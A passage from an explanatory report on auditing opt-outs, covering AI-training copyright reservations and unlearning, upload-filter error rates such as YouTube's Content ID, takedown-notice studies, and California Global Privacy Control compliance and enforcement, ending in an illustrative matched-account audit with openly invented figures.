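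GEMA had opted out. It declared a reservation on its website, required licensees to do the same from 2023, and wrote to OpenAI's parent company about it in December 2023. But the opt-out applies to the copies in the corpus, which GEMA's claim did not cover. Under the court's reasoning, GEMA would have won its claim over the memorised lyrics even without an opt-out.

On 31 July 2026, *GEMA gewinnt gegen Suno* (2026) reported that the OpenAI judgment was still under appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. That day the Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno, in a judgment that is not final either. Suno denied copying songs directly but conceded that it had used "Forever Young" and other songs during development. In both cases the developer's concession was better evidence of use than any membership inference test could have been.

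### From the corpus to the reserved source

A work's presence in the corpus, even if undisputed, doesn't prove that the developer ignored an opt-out. The auditor also has to show that the copy came from a source the opt-out covered and that the developer collected it after the opt-out took effect.

When a model recites song lyrics, the output doesn't show whether the training copy came from a website with a reservation or when that copy was made. OpenAI pointed to websites that had supposedly published the lyrics without a reservation, but according to LG München I, screenshots showed reservations on most of them. Some copies could also predate Germany's general mining exception.

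| Evidence | The work was in the corpus | The copy came from the reserved site | The developer took it after the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss on an article | Weak | None | None |
| Long passage recited | Strong | None | Only if the work first appeared after the opt-out |
| Planted string ranks first of 1,000 | Strong for the page that carried it | Strong if the string appeared nowhere else | Strong if the string went online after the opt-out |

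Training on opted-out works is easier to detect for newspapers than for songwriters because newspapers publish new works every day. If a newspaper opted out in 2023 and a model reproduces an article from 2025, somebody copied the article after the opt-out, though perhaps from another website.

A publisher can also trace where a copy came from by planting different strings in different versions of its articles. Suppose its opt-out takes effect on 1 March 2026. Its pages carry string A until then and string B from 3 March, by which time crawlers should have reread robots.txt. A partner newspaper that reprints the articles receives string C. The publisher draws each string from a separate set of 1,000. If B ranks first in its set, the developer very probably trained on a copy of the publisher's own pages made after the opt-out. If only C ranks first in its set, the copy probably came through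 the partner.

String B does not identify who made the copy. The developer might have bought the copy from a scraping company or taken it from Common Crawl. Giving each crawler its own string, as in the tests of live retrieval, would narrow down the source, but each string would then appear in fewer copies, so the model would be less likely to learn it.

### Opt-outs that arrive after training

When an opt-out arrives after training, the developer can drop the work from future training data, but the existing model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the work. *Machine unlearning* techniques use less computation, adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the work. Some developers only filter the output, which leaves the model unchanged.

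Unlearning is hard for an outsider to verify. It usually counts as successful if the adjusted model gives the same range of answers as one retrained without the work. But the auditor rarely has a retrained model, for the same reasons that nobody can measure the false-positive rate of membership inference. Failure to extract a work is weak evidence of unlearning, since Hayes and colleagues could not extract even texts that they knew the model had trained on.

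The rank test is somewhat better evidence. If a planted string ranked first before unlearning and 400th afterwards, the model has lost at least some of what it learned. But a developer could remove a short random string far more easily than the article around it. The publisher can guard against this by planting several strings and naming only some of them in its removal request.

A negative result is limited evidence that a work has been removed from a model. Suppose a test detects 60% of models that still retain the work and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the work was removed, a negative result should raise that estimate to only about 71%. Logs of a complete retraining run on a corpus without the work would be much more convincing.

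In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that even if unlearning worked perfectly, it could not cure earlier infringement, because the infringement is complete as soon as the developer makes an unauthorised copy. They compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. They want developers to prove instead that they handled the data lawfully before training.

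They also argue that the model's parameters remain an infringing copy as long as somebody could recover the work from them. This is a good objection to output filters, which don't change the parameters. It is a weaker objection to the perfect unlearning they assume, because no prompt could then extract the work, though someone might still recover it by examining the parameters directly.

The thief comparison applies only if the original copying was unlawful. If a developer copied an article in breach of a valid opt-out, the auditor should count a missed opt-out even if the developer later removes the article's influence from the model. If the developer copied the article lawfully before the publisher opted out, there was no infringement to remedy, but it is disputed whether the opt-out covers later training runs on the stored copy.

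Removal could still matter in the second case. If the appeal court upholds the Munich ruling, a model that has memorised the article contains an unlawful copy regardless of when the publisher opted out. Successful unlearning would end that infringement, so a publisher seeking an injunction would have good reason to demand it.

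## Measuring wrongful exclusion with the record of upload filters

Most of the tests described so far are better at detecting missed opt-outs than wrongful exclusions. A publisher can look for its article in a corpus or a model, but a page that a filter dropped by mistake leaves no trace for outsiders to find. The closest evidence comes from upload filters, which compare files uploaded to a platform with a database of protected works and block or flag the matches. *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) describes their use as widespread and places the European Union at the forefront of regulating them.

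Upload filters have left a longer record than any other automated copyright system. YouTube launched its filter, Content ID, in 2007 and has published figures on it since 2021. An archive now called Lumen has collected takedown notices sent to Google since 2002, and the EU runs a public database of platforms' moderation decisions. But most of this record consists of counts of decisions, with very little data on errors.

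### How a filter matches a file

To use Content ID, a rightholder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song, and declares which rights it owns in which countries. It also chooses whether YouTube should block matching videos, pay the rightholder the advertising revenue from them, or only report their viewing figures.

The software reduces the reference file to a fingerprint, a sequence of short codes that describe, for example, the strongest frequencies in each fraction of a second. It does the same with every upload and looks for a run of codes that occurs in both files in the same order and at the same spacing. Because the codes keep only coarse features of the sound, a match can survive compression and some background noise. The designers also choose the minimum length of a matching run. A shorter minimum catches more copied clips, but also more lawful quotations.

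If a music teacher uploads a ten-minute lecture containing 20 seconds of an orchestra's recording, YouTube's Content ID can establish that the 20 seconds come from the reference file. But it relies on the rightholder to declare who owns the recording, and it cannot determine from the sound whether the excerpt is a lawful quotation or whether the teacher has a licence. A correct match can therefore still lead to a wrongful claim. In its first transparency report, YouTube acknowledged that "flawed or conflicting ownership data" causes problems and that careless use of the system could harm lawful expression.

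### Article 17 and the limit on filtering

EU platforms used not to be directly liable for infringing uploads unless they actively contributed to them, according to Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive changed this for services that make money by hosting and organising large amounts of users' uploads. Such a platform now needs permission for the protected works its users upload. If it has none, it is liable unless it can show that it:

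- made best efforts to get permission;
- made best efforts, by high industry standards, to keep out specific works about which rightholders had given it the "relevant and necessary information";
- acted quickly on notices from rightholders and made best efforts to prevent the same works from being uploaded again.

Article 17 does not mention filters, but a platform that receives millions of files has no other practical way to comply. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Under Article 17(9), users must have a quick and effective way to complain, and a human must review decisions to block or remove content.

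Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering provisions of Article 17, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided on 26 April 2022, the Court agreed that the article in effect obliges large platforms to filter uploads in advance and that this limits freedom of expression, but upheld it because of its safeguards. It held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block content if they would need to make their own legal assessment to find it unlawful.

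In the Court's reading, platforms must succeed in protecting lawful uploads but need only make their best efforts to keep protected works out. The Court did not say how many mistakes a filter can make and still distinguish "adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads. An auditor can therefore measure a filter's error rate but has no legal threshold to compare it with.

### YouTube's figures for 2025

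YouTube's latest transparency report covers 2025. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (TorrentFreak is a news site about copyright and piracy) gives these numbers:

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favour | 67.42% |
| Claims that uploaders contested to the last stage | 10,698 |
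| Lawsuits that followed | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

In more than 90% of claims, rightholders let the video stay online and took the advertising revenue. A court could have considered at most about a hundred of the 2.5 billion claims.

The 67% depends on whether claimants upheld their own claims, so it does not independently show that the other claims were wrong. Under the rules in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant has 30 days to answer a dispute. The uploader wins if the claimant releases the claim or does not reply, and the claimant wins if it upholds the claim. A record company might let a correct claim lapse because the video has few views, or uphold a wrong one without looking closely. Uploaders won 75% of their appeals against rejections in 2025, so claimants probably rejected many good disputes.

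### From disputes to an error rate

The share of claims that were wrong depends on both disputed and undisputed claims:

```
share wrong = d × w + (1 − d) × u

d = share of claims that uploaders disputed
w = share of disputed claims that were wrong
u = share of undisputed claims that were wrong
```

In YouTube's figures, uploaders disputed 0.513% of claims (d). If every dispute resolved for the uploader concerned a wrong claim, and every other disputed claim was right, then 67.42% of disputed claims were wrong (w). The figures don't measure u, the share of undisputed claims that were wrong, and more than 99% of claims were undisputed.

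If every undisputed claim was right, u is zero and the share of wrong claims is 0.513% × 67.42%, or about 0.35%, which is 8.7 million claims. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, the share is 67%, or about 1.7 billion claims. The published figures fit both results, and the second is nearly 200 times the first.

Another way to calculate the range is to ask how many uploaders dispute a claim when it is wrong:

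| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Wrong claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1% | 866 million | 35% |
| 0.51% | 1.7 billion | 67% |

The last row is based on the assumption that uploaders dispute wrong claims no more often than right ones. People with a good case have more reason to object, so the true share of wrong claims is probably well below 67%. The first row is just as hard to believe, since it requires every uploader who received a wrong claim to have disputed it. Even 0.35% is not a strict minimum, because some of the claims that lapsed may have been correct.

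These percentages are shares of claims, not of lawful uploads, so none of them is a rate of wrongful exclusion. YouTube does not publish how many lawful uploads Content ID checked.

### Why uploaders rarely dispute claims

Rightholders can argue that disputes are rare because the matches are correct. YouTube tells uploaders about claims and lets them object online, and many uploaders know that they used somebody else's song. YouTube also limits Content ID to 7,626 approved rightholders, of whom 4,454 used it in 2025. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers late 2023, cites the dispute rate of under 1% in arguing that uploaders can assert their rights. In 2024, uploaders also disputed a smaller share of automated claims (0.54%) than of claims that rightholders made by hand (1.13%), according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content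 ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

Critics answer that uploaders are afraid to object. In a white paper that includes interviews with three long-time video makers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that Content ID exploits YouTube's dominance and creators' fear of the law to keep them from challenging it. The help page *Dispute a Content ID claim* suggests that unsure users seek legal advice and warns that repeated or malicious abuse of the process can bring penalties. The interviews can show that some uploaders are deterred, but three are too few to show how common this is.

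Indifference alone could explain why many uploaders don't dispute claims. Most claims only redirect advertising revenue, so the owner of a small channel that earns none loses nothing by leaving a wrong claim in place. This would make the dispute rate a poor measure of error even if every uploader felt free to object.

Uploaders object far more often when they lose the video. They appealed against 9.9% of removals that rightholders requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Less accurate requests may explain part of the gap, since YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's requests to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from higher stakes rather than lower accuracy.

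Critics can also cite the high success rate of disputes as a sign that claimants make many claims they cannot defend. Rightholders can reply that only people with strong cases bother to dispute, so the rate is weak evidence about undisputed claims.

YouTube could settle much of this argument by having independent lawyers review 400 randomly chosen claims, which would measure accuracy better than the dispute statistics for 2.5 billion claims do. If the lawyers found 20 wrong claims, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong claims would be 3.3% to 7.6%.

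### Takedown notices that researchers read by hand

Researchers have done this kind of review for takedown notices, in which a rightholder asks a service to remove material or a search engine to drop a link. Unlike upload filters, these notices concern material that is already online, but large rightholders also use software to find matches and send the notices.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports on a review by researchers and law students of a random sample from more than 108 million requests that Lumen received over six months. All the sampled requests appeared to be automated. In 4.2% of them, the targeted material clearly did not match the work the sender named. The margin of error is 2.29 percentage points, so between 2 and 7 million requests in the full set probably had this defect. Another 28.4% had other features that made their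 validity questionable. Among the problems, 7.3% of requests raised a possible defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and 2.3% concerned matters the procedure does not cover, such as trademarks or defamation.

Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices, the formal objections that US law provides for. Owners of the targeted sites may not have known that a search engine had dropped their links. An auditor who had used disputes to measure errors would have reported an error rate of zero, although about one request in 25 was plainly wrong. This is the best evidence in the record that a lack of disputes does not show accuracy.

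Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* correctly objects that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google, so the widely reported figure of almost 30% questionable notices does not describe all takedown notices. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed receive few notices and still review them by hand. The objection does not weaken the result for Google's search engine, but a questionable notice is not necessarily wrong. Google helped fund the study, but according to the researchers it neither directed their methods nor reviewed the results before publication.

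In a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search, 70.2% were questionable, but one person had sent nearly 53% of the sample, and none of that person's requests concerned copyright. Among the remaining requests, 36.8% were questionable. A single sender can therefore distort an error rate, just as one platform's default can distort a count of opt-outs.

Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied a random sample of 9,890 requests sent to Google between May and October 2013 to remove search results for Israeli websites. According to *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a wiki of copyright research, 66% of the requests had nothing to do with copyright. Most of those senders wanted to remove material they considered inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. About 5% of the sample probably targeted lawful material, and nobody filed a counter-notice.

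Israelis may have misused the copyright form because a fast removal procedure attracts people with other grievances. Copyright Evidence suggests instead that they misused it because, unlike Europeans, they had no separate form for "right to be forgotten" requests. The dates do not support this, since Google opened the European form only in 2014.

These findings may be one-sided. In a survey of the research, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that many such studies come from academics or advocates with an interest in free expression, and that rightholders have published little comparable data on services' failures to remove infringing material.

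### Removed videos and test uploads

Gray and Suzor (2020) studied video removals on YouTube without its internal records. They took a random sample of 76.7 million videos, recorded which ones had disappeared, and collected the reason YouTube displayed for each removal. They then trained a language model to identify full movies, gameplay, sports and "hacks" (tutorials on getting around copy protection), which gave them about 13 million videos to analyse by category. According to Copyright Evidence's *Gray and Suzor (2020)*, they collected the data in 2016 and 2017.

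Users had removed most of the missing videos themselves. Account terminations were the next most common reason, followed by Content ID blocks, and formal takedown notices were the least common. Removal rates were very high for pirated films and sports but low for gameplay, where music companies made most of the claims that led to removals. Gray and Suzor conclude that rightholders have a good deal of discretion in this heavily automated system because they decide which matches to enforce.

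The method measures removals but cannot establish which ones were wrongful. It also omits claims that leave a video online, which are now the large majority, and it counts a deletion as the user's own choice even when the user deleted the video after receiving a claim.

Test uploads measure errors more directly, because the auditor knows the legal status of every file. Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren uploaded a small set of files to platforms in Israel, including one video protected by fair use, one that infringed nothing and several that infringed. IPKat (2017), a blog on intellectual property law, reports that platforms removed both infringing and non-infringing files and followed no uniform standard. Perel warned that such tests may breach the platforms' terms of use and US computer-intrusion law, and called for legal protection for research.

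In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert scaled up this design by uploading several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, so that nobody else could watch them. They describe Content ID's technology as advanced, which fits the argument that the system's harder problems concern ownership and legal status.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms to study how much of their moderation is automated and in which countries the decisions apply. These statements show how platforms act, but each is the platform's own account of its decision, so it cannot show whether the decision was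 right.

The numbers also depend heavily on what each company reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counts 51.88 million statements from YouTube and 169.07 million from Pinterest. Pinterest filed about 2.0 statements per monthly user, YouTube 0.11 and X 0.003. The nearly 600-fold difference between Pinterest and X probably reflects how the companies count as well as how they moderate.

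The database has even larger gaps for copyright. In the 30 days before 27 July 2024, YouTube submitted more than 946,000 intellectual property decisions to it, more than any other platform, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*. Content ID generated about 180 million claims worldwide in an average month that year, roughly 190 times as many. EU users make up far more than 1/190 of YouTube's audience, so the database evidently omits most claims, perhaps because YouTube does not report those that only redirect revenue.

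Creatives Unite's *DSA* reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through internal complaint systems. The figure covers all kinds of content and, like YouTube's 67%, includes only decisions that somebody challenged, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it as the share of all decisions that were mistaken.

### What an opt-out audit can borrow

The record of upload filters is a good guide to wrongful exclusion when opt-outs are attached to works, such as entries in a registry that a developer compares with its corpus. It is a weaker guide for robots.txt, because a crawler can obey a rule for a web address without recognising any work. Crawlers instead exclude material wrongly when they misread files or follow delegated opt-outs that the rightholder never chose.

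A registry of works will attract false claims of ownership. YouTube's experience suggests that limiting who can make claims reduces them, since its open web form has a much higher rate of attempted abuse than its restricted tools. But limits also shut out small rightholders. In 2025, 295,531 rightholders used the web form, compared with 4,454 who used Content ID. An auditor of an open registry should draw a random sample of entries, ask for proof of ownership, and check whether a few people account for most of the false ones. The Israeli requests suggest also looking for false entries made for other reasons. For example, a politician might register a critical article as his own work to keep it out of AI models.

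Matching software will also exclude lawful uses that it cannot distinguish from copies. If a developer drops every document that contains at least 20% of an opted-out article, it would lose a 1,000-word blog post that quotes a quarter of a news story, even if the blogger wrote 850 of those words. A higher threshold would save the post but let through copies cut to a fifth of their original length.

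The German statute that implements Article 17 requires platforms to presume that certain small uses are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of music or 160 characters of text, if the upload combines them with other content and uses less than half of the work. A developer could adopt a similar rule for short quotations. The exact limits would be arbitrary, but an auditor could test whether the filter follows them.

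Random audits carry over from upload filters almost unchanged. An auditor with access to the filter can have lawyers classify a random sample of excluded documents to estimate the share that were wrongly excluded. To estimate how often the filter excludes documents it should keep, the auditor can run such documents through it, including ordinary pages, quotations, licensed copies and works whose copyright has expired. These tests need to include many obscure documents, because a filter that handles famous works well may have poor ownership data for the rest.

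An AI opt-out system also needs an appeals process, because an author may find that a stranger has registered her book, or a shop owner may learn that a hosting company opted out on his behalf. On YouTube, the claimant is the first to answer a dispute over its own claim, which an opt-out system should avoid. A registry could instead send contested entries to a neutral reviewer and record whether each one ended in a decision, a withdrawal or a missed deadline. Auditors could then avoid counting unanswered complaints as proven errors.

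### Exclusions that nobody notices

The comparison with upload filters fails because YouTube tells an uploader about a claim, while a developer that drops a blog post from its corpus tells nobody. The blogger cannot object to a decision she doesn't know about, so an appeals log for training data might be almost empty even if the filter made many mistakes. The site owners in Urban's sample were probably in a similar position.

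The blogger may not have a legal complaint either. Article 17(7) protects people who upload lawful content, and the Court of Justice tied that protection to freedom of expression, but Article 4 gives authors no right to be included in a corpus. The page stays online, so its author loses much less than someone whose video is blocked. The author may still lose some influence on what AI models learn, which matters to a small-language publisher or a company that wants its products covered in chatbot answers.

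Platforms and AI developers also have different commercial incentives. A platform loses very little by wrongly blocking one video, while Article 17 may make it liable for an infringing video that it lets through, which gives it a reason to over-block. AI developers also risk liability for missed opt-outs, but they want as much good text as they can get, so they have more reason than a video platform to keep doubtful material. The error rates of upload filters therefore cannot serve as estimates for AI developers' filters, even where the matching technology is the same.

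Some site owners could learn of an exclusion if a registry notified them whenever somebody registered a page from their domain. For other exclusions, the auditor has to draw a random sample of sites from the list of dropped documents and ask their owners whether they meant to opt out. With an open project such as Apertus, outsiders can do this.

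## Testing opt-outs made by individuals

Individuals can also opt out of some uses of their personal data. A newspaper's robots.txt file is meant for any crawler that reads it, but a person usually sends her request to a single company, often one where she has an account. The company must then work out which of its records concern her. Its duty to honor the request comes from privacy law, which protects information about a person regardless of who wrote or photographed it. For example, a stranger who appears in a photograph has to rely on privacy law, while the photographer can reserve her rights under copyright law.

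Opt-outs made by individuals are in some ways easier to audit, because an auditor can open an account, opt out and watch what the company does. People can also usually demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, a right that authors don't have over training corpora. A company can still err in two ways, by ignoring a person's refusal or by acting on one she never made.

### Objecting to AI training on social-media posts

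The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interests". A company can use legitimate interests if its reasons for the processing outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Article 21 then lets each person object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, so the right is weaker than a copyright reservation, which needs no reasons.

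In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train AI on Europeans' public posts, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the plan covered everything adults had ever made public on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos and captions. Meta offered forms for objecting. Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* reports that Meta told users about the plan through app notifications or email.

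A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, finding that the plan complied with the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. The judges noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users of their right to object, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*. They found that Meta's interest outweighed that of users, even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. Freshfields finds the decision convincing. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

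This ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. It came four days before the training began, so the judges could not have had evidence about whether Meta kept objectors' posts out of the training data. If the forms do not work, one of the safeguards in Meta's favour would be much weaker.

An auditor can at least test Meta's objection forms, and should record whether Meta demands a reason, whether it confirms the objection, and whether one objection covers both Facebook and Instagram. Deciding what counts as a missed opt-out is harder. Meta can find an objector's own posts through her account, but she may also appear in a friend's public photo or a stranger's comment. To filter those out, Meta would have to recognise her in other people's posts, which means processing more of her data.

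### California's opt-outs and the browser signal

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. A sale is a transfer for money or anything else of value. Sharing is a transfer for advertising based on a person's activity across websites, whether or not anyone pays. The law covers for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.

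People can opt out through a link on the business's website or through Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal that a browser sends with every request. It is a single line:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

GPC is the closest thing in privacy law to robots.txt, because software can read it and it goes to every site the person visits. A site that receives it must pass the refusal on to the advertising companies whose code runs on its pages. The signal seems to reflect what people want. In the survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 81% of participants correctly understood GPC and 94% said they would turn it on.

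Grigsby (2026) explains in *GPC Opt Out* that since 1 January 2026, websites have had to confirm to visitors that they honored the opt-out signal. From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer an easy way to send it. Regulations that California approved in September 2025 also require businesses, by 1 January 2027, to let people opt out of automated systems that make significant decisions about them, such as on loans or jobs. There are exceptions, for example where the business lets people appeal to a human.

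An outsider will struggle to test this second opt-out, because a rejected applicant cannot see whether a person or software rejected her. A refusal three seconds after she applies suggests that no human read the application, but one that arrives after two days could come from either. The opt-out covers only decisions about her, so it doesn't stop a company from training a model on her data.

### How often websites honor the signal

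Without creating an account, researchers can test whether a site respects GPC by visiting it twice, first with the signal off and then with it on. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) used this method to check the US Privacy String, a short code in which a site records for its advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. The researchers counted a site as respecting GPC if the code changed to "opted out" on the second visit.

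Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, extended the method to 11,708 sites and four kinds of opt-out record. Their crawler used a Los Angeles network address. It checked each site for code from companies that buy or collect personal information, read the site's opt-out records, sent the Global Privacy Control signal, reloaded the page and read the records again. They counted a site as compliant only if every record it used showed the opt-out.

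| Crawl | Sites with evidence of selling or sharing and at least one record | Sites that opted the visitor out |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 1,411 (44%) |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 1,473 (43%) |
| April 2024 | 3,566 | 1,620 (45%) |

The percentages leave out most of the sites that appeared to sell or share data. Two thirds of the 9,578 such sites in December 2023 had no record to read. Confirmed opt-outs were therefore only 15% of the total, and nobody knows what the sites without records did. Some sites also had no legal duty. The researchers estimated from traffic figures that the law covered 47% to 62% of the 9,578, though others might be covered because of their revenue.

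The software agreed with the researchers' reading on all 100 sites they checked by hand. But an opt-out record shows only what the site tells its advertising partners. The rate overstates compliance if those partners ignore the record, and understates it if a site stops the trackers without updating the record.

webXray, a privacy-auditing firm, looked at advertising cookies instead. These are small files that let an advertising company recognise a browser. In its audit of April 2026, it visited 7,587 sites popular in California with and without GPC, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite an opt-out. By company, the failure rates were 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft, as given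 in The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026).

The 45% of sites that opted visitors out in 2024 were counted from what sites recorded, while the 55% that set cookies in 2026 were counted from what browsers received. The figures also cover different sets of sites, so they are not two parts of one result, even though they add up to 100%.

Microsoft, Google and Meta all disputed the audit. Microsoft said some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes, and Google said webXray had misunderstood its products. According to The Record's *Big Tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*, Meta said GPC restricts how data is shared, not whether it is collected. Meta's point is a serious objection to treating each cookie as a violation, because a company may receive data after an opt-out if it acts only as the website's service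 provider, under a contract that limits what it does with the data.

However, webXray also found that Meta's tracking code never checks for the opt-out signal. Unless the website blocks that code, Meta receives the visitor's data either way, and outsiders cannot see what Meta does with it. webXray's rates are therefore better as estimates of how often data reaches advertising companies after an opt-out than as evidence of illegal use. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that the firm also has an interest in high numbers, because it markets its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations.

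### What California's regulators found

Regulators can combine tests like these with a company's own records. California's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, and the state's Attorney General have both brought cases over opt-outs that failed.

| Company | Main failures | Penalty | Some of the required changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, March 2025 | Demanded too much information; took two clicks to refuse cookies and one to accept them | $632,500 | Ask only for necessary data; add a "Reject All" button; apply GPC to known customers |
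| Healthline, July 2025 | Sent readers' data to advertisers after they opted out | $1.55 million | Process GPC; stop revealing which diagnosis articles people read; test its opt-outs |
| Tractor Supply, September 2025 | Opt-out form had no effect on trackers; ignored GPC until July 2024 | $1.35 million | Scan for trackers every quarter; review recipients of data every year |
| Polaris, November 2026 | Required email verification; a "Decline All" button could itself trigger a tracker | $910,986 | Scan trackers every quarter; consult a technical specialist |
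| Hertz, November 2026 | Failed to process opt-out signals | $1.55 million | Test opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices |

A scan of website traffic would not detect Honda's main failure. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2025), Honda's opt-out form required eight pieces of information, although the company generally needed two to find a person in its database. Between July and September 2023, Honda demanded excessive information from at least 119 people, refused at least 20 who failed its identity check, and made at least 14 confirm that they had authorised someone else to opt out for them.

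The fine included $382,500 for these 153 instances, or $2,500 each. An auditor who counts only accepted requests would miss all 20 refusals. The agency explained that deletion requests need an identity check because an impostor could do real harm, whereas a false opt-out does little or no harm. The rules thus allow some wrongful exclusions to reduce missed opt-outs. The agency has since acted against LocateSmarter, a data broker that demanded Social Security numbers before letting people opt out, according to CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision and Stipulated Order LocateSmarter LLC* (2026).

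Healthline, a health information website, had to report on its compliance for three years, according to Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces $1.55M CCPA Settlement with Healthline.com*. The investigation of Tractor Supply began with a complaint from one customer in Placerville. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company* (2025) describes a form that let people request "Do not sell my information" while the website's trackers kept running. The customer would have seen nothing wrong on the form. The agency ordered the company to make its "reject" button as prominent as its "accept" button, fix its contracts with recipients of data, and have an officer or director certify compliance every year. The reports on the company's yearly reviews are confidential, so customers cannot check them.

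*CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that when agency staff clicked "Decline All" on the website of Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, the click itself sent personal information to Meta. A test that began recording after the click would have missed this. Some trackers also caused the browser to contact other advertising companies, so the agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit. An audit could therefore report one failed opt-out or at least five violations for the same visit, and has to specify which it is counting.

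Honda and Polaris neither admitted nor denied most of the findings in their settlements, but the orders still give auditors a useful list of places to look. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) lists tests of both Hertz's live website and its staging version, where developers try out changes before release. WilmerHale's *California Privacy Protection Agency Issues Largest Monetary Penalty to Date* (2025) reports that California, Colorado and Connecticut began contacting companies that might be ignoring GPC in September 2025.

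### Matched accounts

Visiting a site twice works for anonymous browsing, but many companies link a person's data to her account. To test those, an auditor can create pairs of accounts that are as alike as possible and opt out with one of each pair:

1. Create the accounts with similar invented profiles, on the same type of device and in the same region. Give each one its own email address, browser and network address.
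2. Run the same script of searches, page views and purchases in every account for two weeks. Check that the two halves of each pair look alike before anyone opts out.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and opt out with the chosen account. Start recording network traffic before the click.
4. Wait as long as the law allows the company, which is up to 15 business days in California. Then run the script again.
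5. Request a copy of each account's data, and repeat the checks after a month.

Separate network addresses matter because advertising companies may treat accounts at one address as a single household. The opted-out account could then receive advertisements based on the comparison account's browsing. Invented accounts and test uploads may both breach the company's terms.

| Measure | What a difference between the halves can show | Main weakness |
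|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The opt-out changed which companies receive data from the browser or app | Misses transfers between companies' servers |
| Advertisements | The opt-out changed how advertisers target the person | Very noisy; an advertisement may match the page and not the person |
| Copies of account data | The company recorded the opt-out and the recipients it admits to | The company writes the answer |
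| Settings over time | The opt-out lapsed after an update or a new login | Shows the setting, not its effect |

To check the settings, the auditor should log in on a second device and in the company's other services. Mondaq's *Favoring Compliance Over Fines* describes a California settlement that requires a logged-in user's choice to apply across all services tied to the account. If a stranger later writes to one of the unique email addresses, the only retailer that knew it probably passed it on or lost control of it.

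### Thirty pairs at one retailer

Suppose an auditor creates 30 pairs of accounts at an online retailer and opts out with one account in each. The main measure, fixed in advance, is whether an account's identifier reaches an advertising company during the second run of the script. These results are invented:

| Identifier reached an advertising company | Pairs |
|---|---|
| From both accounts | 11 |
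| Only from the account that had not opted out | 16 |
| Only from the opted-out account | 1 |
| From neither | 2 |

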